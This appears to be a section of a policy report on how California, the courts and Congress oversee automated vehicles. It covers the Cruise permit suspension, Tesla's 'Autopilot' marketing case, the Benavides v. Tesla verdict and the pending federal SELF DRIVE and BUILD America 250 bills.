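California's handling of Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company, shows what a permit adds to federal oversight. In August 2023, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to expand its paid service to all hours. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency crews, stopped at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles' only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, which it considered too drastic, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

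On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, then fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the company had shown officials a video that ended at the car's first stop and had not disclosed that the car then moved off. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the full video, but internet problems had sometimes interrupted it. It also found that staff had not pointed out the dragging. The firm concluded that Cruise had not set out to deceive regulators but had failed to be candid with them.

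The state needed an accurate account to judge whether the cars could stay on the road. A human driver largely caused the initial collision, but Cruise's software caused the dragging, so anyone who saw only the first part of the video could have misjudged the cars.

The suspension removed Cruise's driverless cars from California roads 22 days after the crash, without proof of a safety defect. NHTSA later obtained a recall and a penalty, but neither would have taken the cars off the road as quickly. California's order did not apply in Texas or Arizona, where Cruise also operated, but the company chose to stop driverless service nationwide two days later. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in late 2024.

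An earlier case also shows how state and federal remedies differ. In October 2021, a driverless Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign after a small rounding error had shut down its driving system. California took away the company's driverless permit. NHTSA accepted a software recall of three vehicles and did not require the cars to leave the road permanently, since Pony.ai had already fixed the code. California could also consider whether it still trusted the company to test without a driver.

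In 2026, the DMV gained the intermediate powers it had lacked when it dealt with Cruise. It can now shrink a company's fleet, limit where or when the cars run, or require a person in the vehicle. Regulators may find it easier to act early now that they don't have to choose between an informal request and shutting a company down. These powers will help only if the DMV uses them, and by June 2026 it had acted formally against just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise.

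### California's case over Tesla's names

California's DMV challenged Tesla's marketing of Level 2 systems under its power to license car manufacturers and dealers, because there was no permit for it to suspend. It alleged that Tesla misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and with the statement that the system was designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

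An administrative law judge, who hears disputes involving state agencies, agreed after a five-day hearing in July 2025. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December, the DMV adopted the findings but permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension began. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of Full Self-Driving.

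Tesla avoided a suspension by ceasing to use "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, the state's DMV announced on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). The company also sued to overturn the ruling, telling a Los Angeles court that the order was "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). The suit appears to be still pending.

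The case changed how Tesla described its cars but not how they drove. A more accurate name may reduce misplaced trust, but drivers can still look away. The DMV's finding that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles also weakens the critics' argument that Tesla is testing an ADS and should need California's permits.

### What a court can do: *Benavides v. Tesla*

Unlike the NTSB, a civil court can order a company to hand over evidence for an injured person's claim, divide legal fault and award damages, though it cannot admit a Board report on the crash as evidence. It can also hear cases about crashes that the Board never selects for investigation.

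*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The crash is not among the NTSB's completed Autopilot investigations. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

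Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs accepted that he was at fault but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and had not done enough to keep them attentive. The NTSB had raised both problems after the 2016 Williston crash.

The two sides also fought over the car's data. Tesla had said it did not have a key set of records from the crash, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer, and they became evidence at trial. Tesla's lawyers challenged the extraction, according to Hoodline (2026). A family with no place in a federal investigation can thus sometimes obtain technical evidence through a lawsuit, if it can afford the experts.

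In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the total the company owed to about $243 million. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025).

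Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Business groups and three state attorneys general supported Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that the verdict wrongly created a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, a cap they said Florida law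 required.

That limit would reduce the award only if the court based it on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation. Punitive damages would then be capped at three times that share, about $129 million, and the total award would fall to roughly $172 million. Three times the full $129 million in compensation would be far more than the jury awarded in punitive damages. The appeal still appears to be undecided.

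The argument about non-standard features has some merit, since few cars in 2019 restricted driver assistance to suitable roads. But General Motors had already done so with Super Cruise, and the NTSB had found that Tesla's software could distinguish between types of road. An industry's usual practice is useful evidence of what is reasonable, but if it were a complete defence, manufacturers could avoid liability by all leaving out the same safeguard.

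### What lawsuits leave out

A large verdict can give a manufacturer a financial reason to improve a design even if NHTSA never orders a recall. But the Key Largo verdict came more than six years after the crash and did not require Tesla to change any car. A company can also accept damages as a routine expense. Tesla's refusal to settle for $60 million suggests that, before the trial, it did not expect to owe close to what the jury awarded.

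Most disputes never reach a jury. Tesla had already settled many similar cases or had them dismissed when, in April 2024, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, the driver killed at Mountain View, just before trial. A settlement can compensate a family without producing a public finding about the design. Buyers are separately suing Tesla over its promises about self-driving. Tesla has asked an appeals court to break up their class action, arguing that nothing shows that every buyer saw the web page in question, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

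State legislatures can also limit such suits. A Florida bill in 2026 would have restricted the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, including when they owe punitive damages. It stalled in a state Senate committee in March.

Prosecutors have mostly charged the people behind the wheel. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's test operator in Tempe, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber.

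### The bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed a SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced a new version, H.R. 7390, in February 2026. A second bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, contains a federal framework for automated trucks and buses, though it is mainly a five-year, $580 billion programme for roads, transit and railways.

*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises that framework, but the vote in its title was taken by a committee, not the full House. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* and PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* describe Latta's bill.

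| | SELF DRIVE Act | BUILD America 250 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Vehicles with an ADS | Commercial trucks and buses with an ADS in interstate commerce |
| Safety case | Manufacturers must produce one | The Department of Transportation must write a standard within two years; the safety case must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver |
| Exemptions | Widens the exemption for testing | Leaves the 2,500-vehicle cap alone |
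| State powers | States could not ban the sale of an ADS if its manufacturer has developed a safety case | Existing limits on state truck safety rules would also cover automated trucks |
| Data | A national repository, with reports of crashes and mileage | Makes crash reporting a formal rule and orders a study of whether it is adequate |
| Position in December 2026 | A House subcommittee approved it 12–11 on 10 February; no later vote | A House committee approved it 62–2 on 22 May; not law |

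BUILD America 250, which its supporters describe as a single national framework, would also set strict rules for automated vehicles. It would require a human operator on board any automated vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers would need the proper licence and have to work in the United States. Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours.

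Separately, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, proposed a draft bill that would raise the cap on exemptions from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. But his committee's Motor Vehicle Modernization Act contained no major provisions on automated vehicles when Peters and colleagues reviewed it in June. The higher cap would matter most to companies such as Zoox, whose vehicles have no manual controls.

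Members of Congress have also proposed narrower bills. In 2025, Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act to let driverless trucks cross state lines under federal rules. In the Senate, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, proposed the Stay in Your Lane Act, which would require manufacturers to define an automated vehicle's operational design domain and keep the vehicle within it. In July 2026, Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on how robotaxis should operate around emergency crews, according to *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026). None of these bills had become law.

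The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of the House from January, when the new Congress begins. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee, co-sponsored BUILD America 250 and has said that he will not start from scratch. The bill's truck provisions therefore have a better chance of surviving than Latta's bill, which barely passed a Republican-led subcommittee. However, Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners want Larsen to abandon BUILD America 250, partly because they believe it would speed up the release of untested automated vehicles.

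### Who should decide whether the cars may operate?

Industry groups want one set of national rules. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents developers, praised the SELF DRIVE Act. The American Trucking Associations backed a separate bill to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). Latta argued that national standards would settle open questions about passenger and public safety.

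Safety groups fear that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them with strong federal ones. In testimony on the draft SELF DRIVE Act, the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about what it called a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority" (Brooks, 2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, co-sponsored the bill but later withdrew her support and voted against it. She still expected the two parties to agree on a framework eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

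State and local officials disagree about oversight. California's DMV director, Steve Gordon, said the state's new rules would help the industry grow while making manufacturers more accountable. In 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject Waymo's citywide expansion because of stopped cars and erratic driving. Texas prevents its cities from setting their own rules. The three attorneys general who backed Tesla worried more about the size of damages than about gaps in oversight.

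The industry's complaint about conflicting state rules is strongest for trucks, which may cross several states in a day. A taxi service stays within a metropolitan area, so its operator can adapt to one state's rules at a time. Waymo has its largest operations in California, the state with the most demanding rules. Different state laws may add to its costs, but they have not stopped it from growing.

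The SELF DRIVE Act's wording on state powers would probably lead to lawsuits. The act would stop a state from prohibiting the sale of an automated vehicle or its introduction into interstate commerce "if the manufacturer develops a safety case". California could argue that its permits regulate how cars operate on its roads, not whether anyone may sell them. A robotaxi company could answer that refusing a permit has the same effect as a ban, because the company doesn't sell its cars and makes money only by operating them.

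The clause also makes the loss of state power depend on a document that the manufacturer writes. A safety case can be poor, and Uber's experience in Tempe shows why someone outside the company should check its assumptions. Congress could address this by limiting state bans only after NHTSA has reviewed the safety case and found it adequate. It could also state expressly that states may still suspend a company's operations after a dangerous event or a misleading account of one. Manufacturers would then have a single national test for their vehicles, and California could still suspend a company as it did Cruise.
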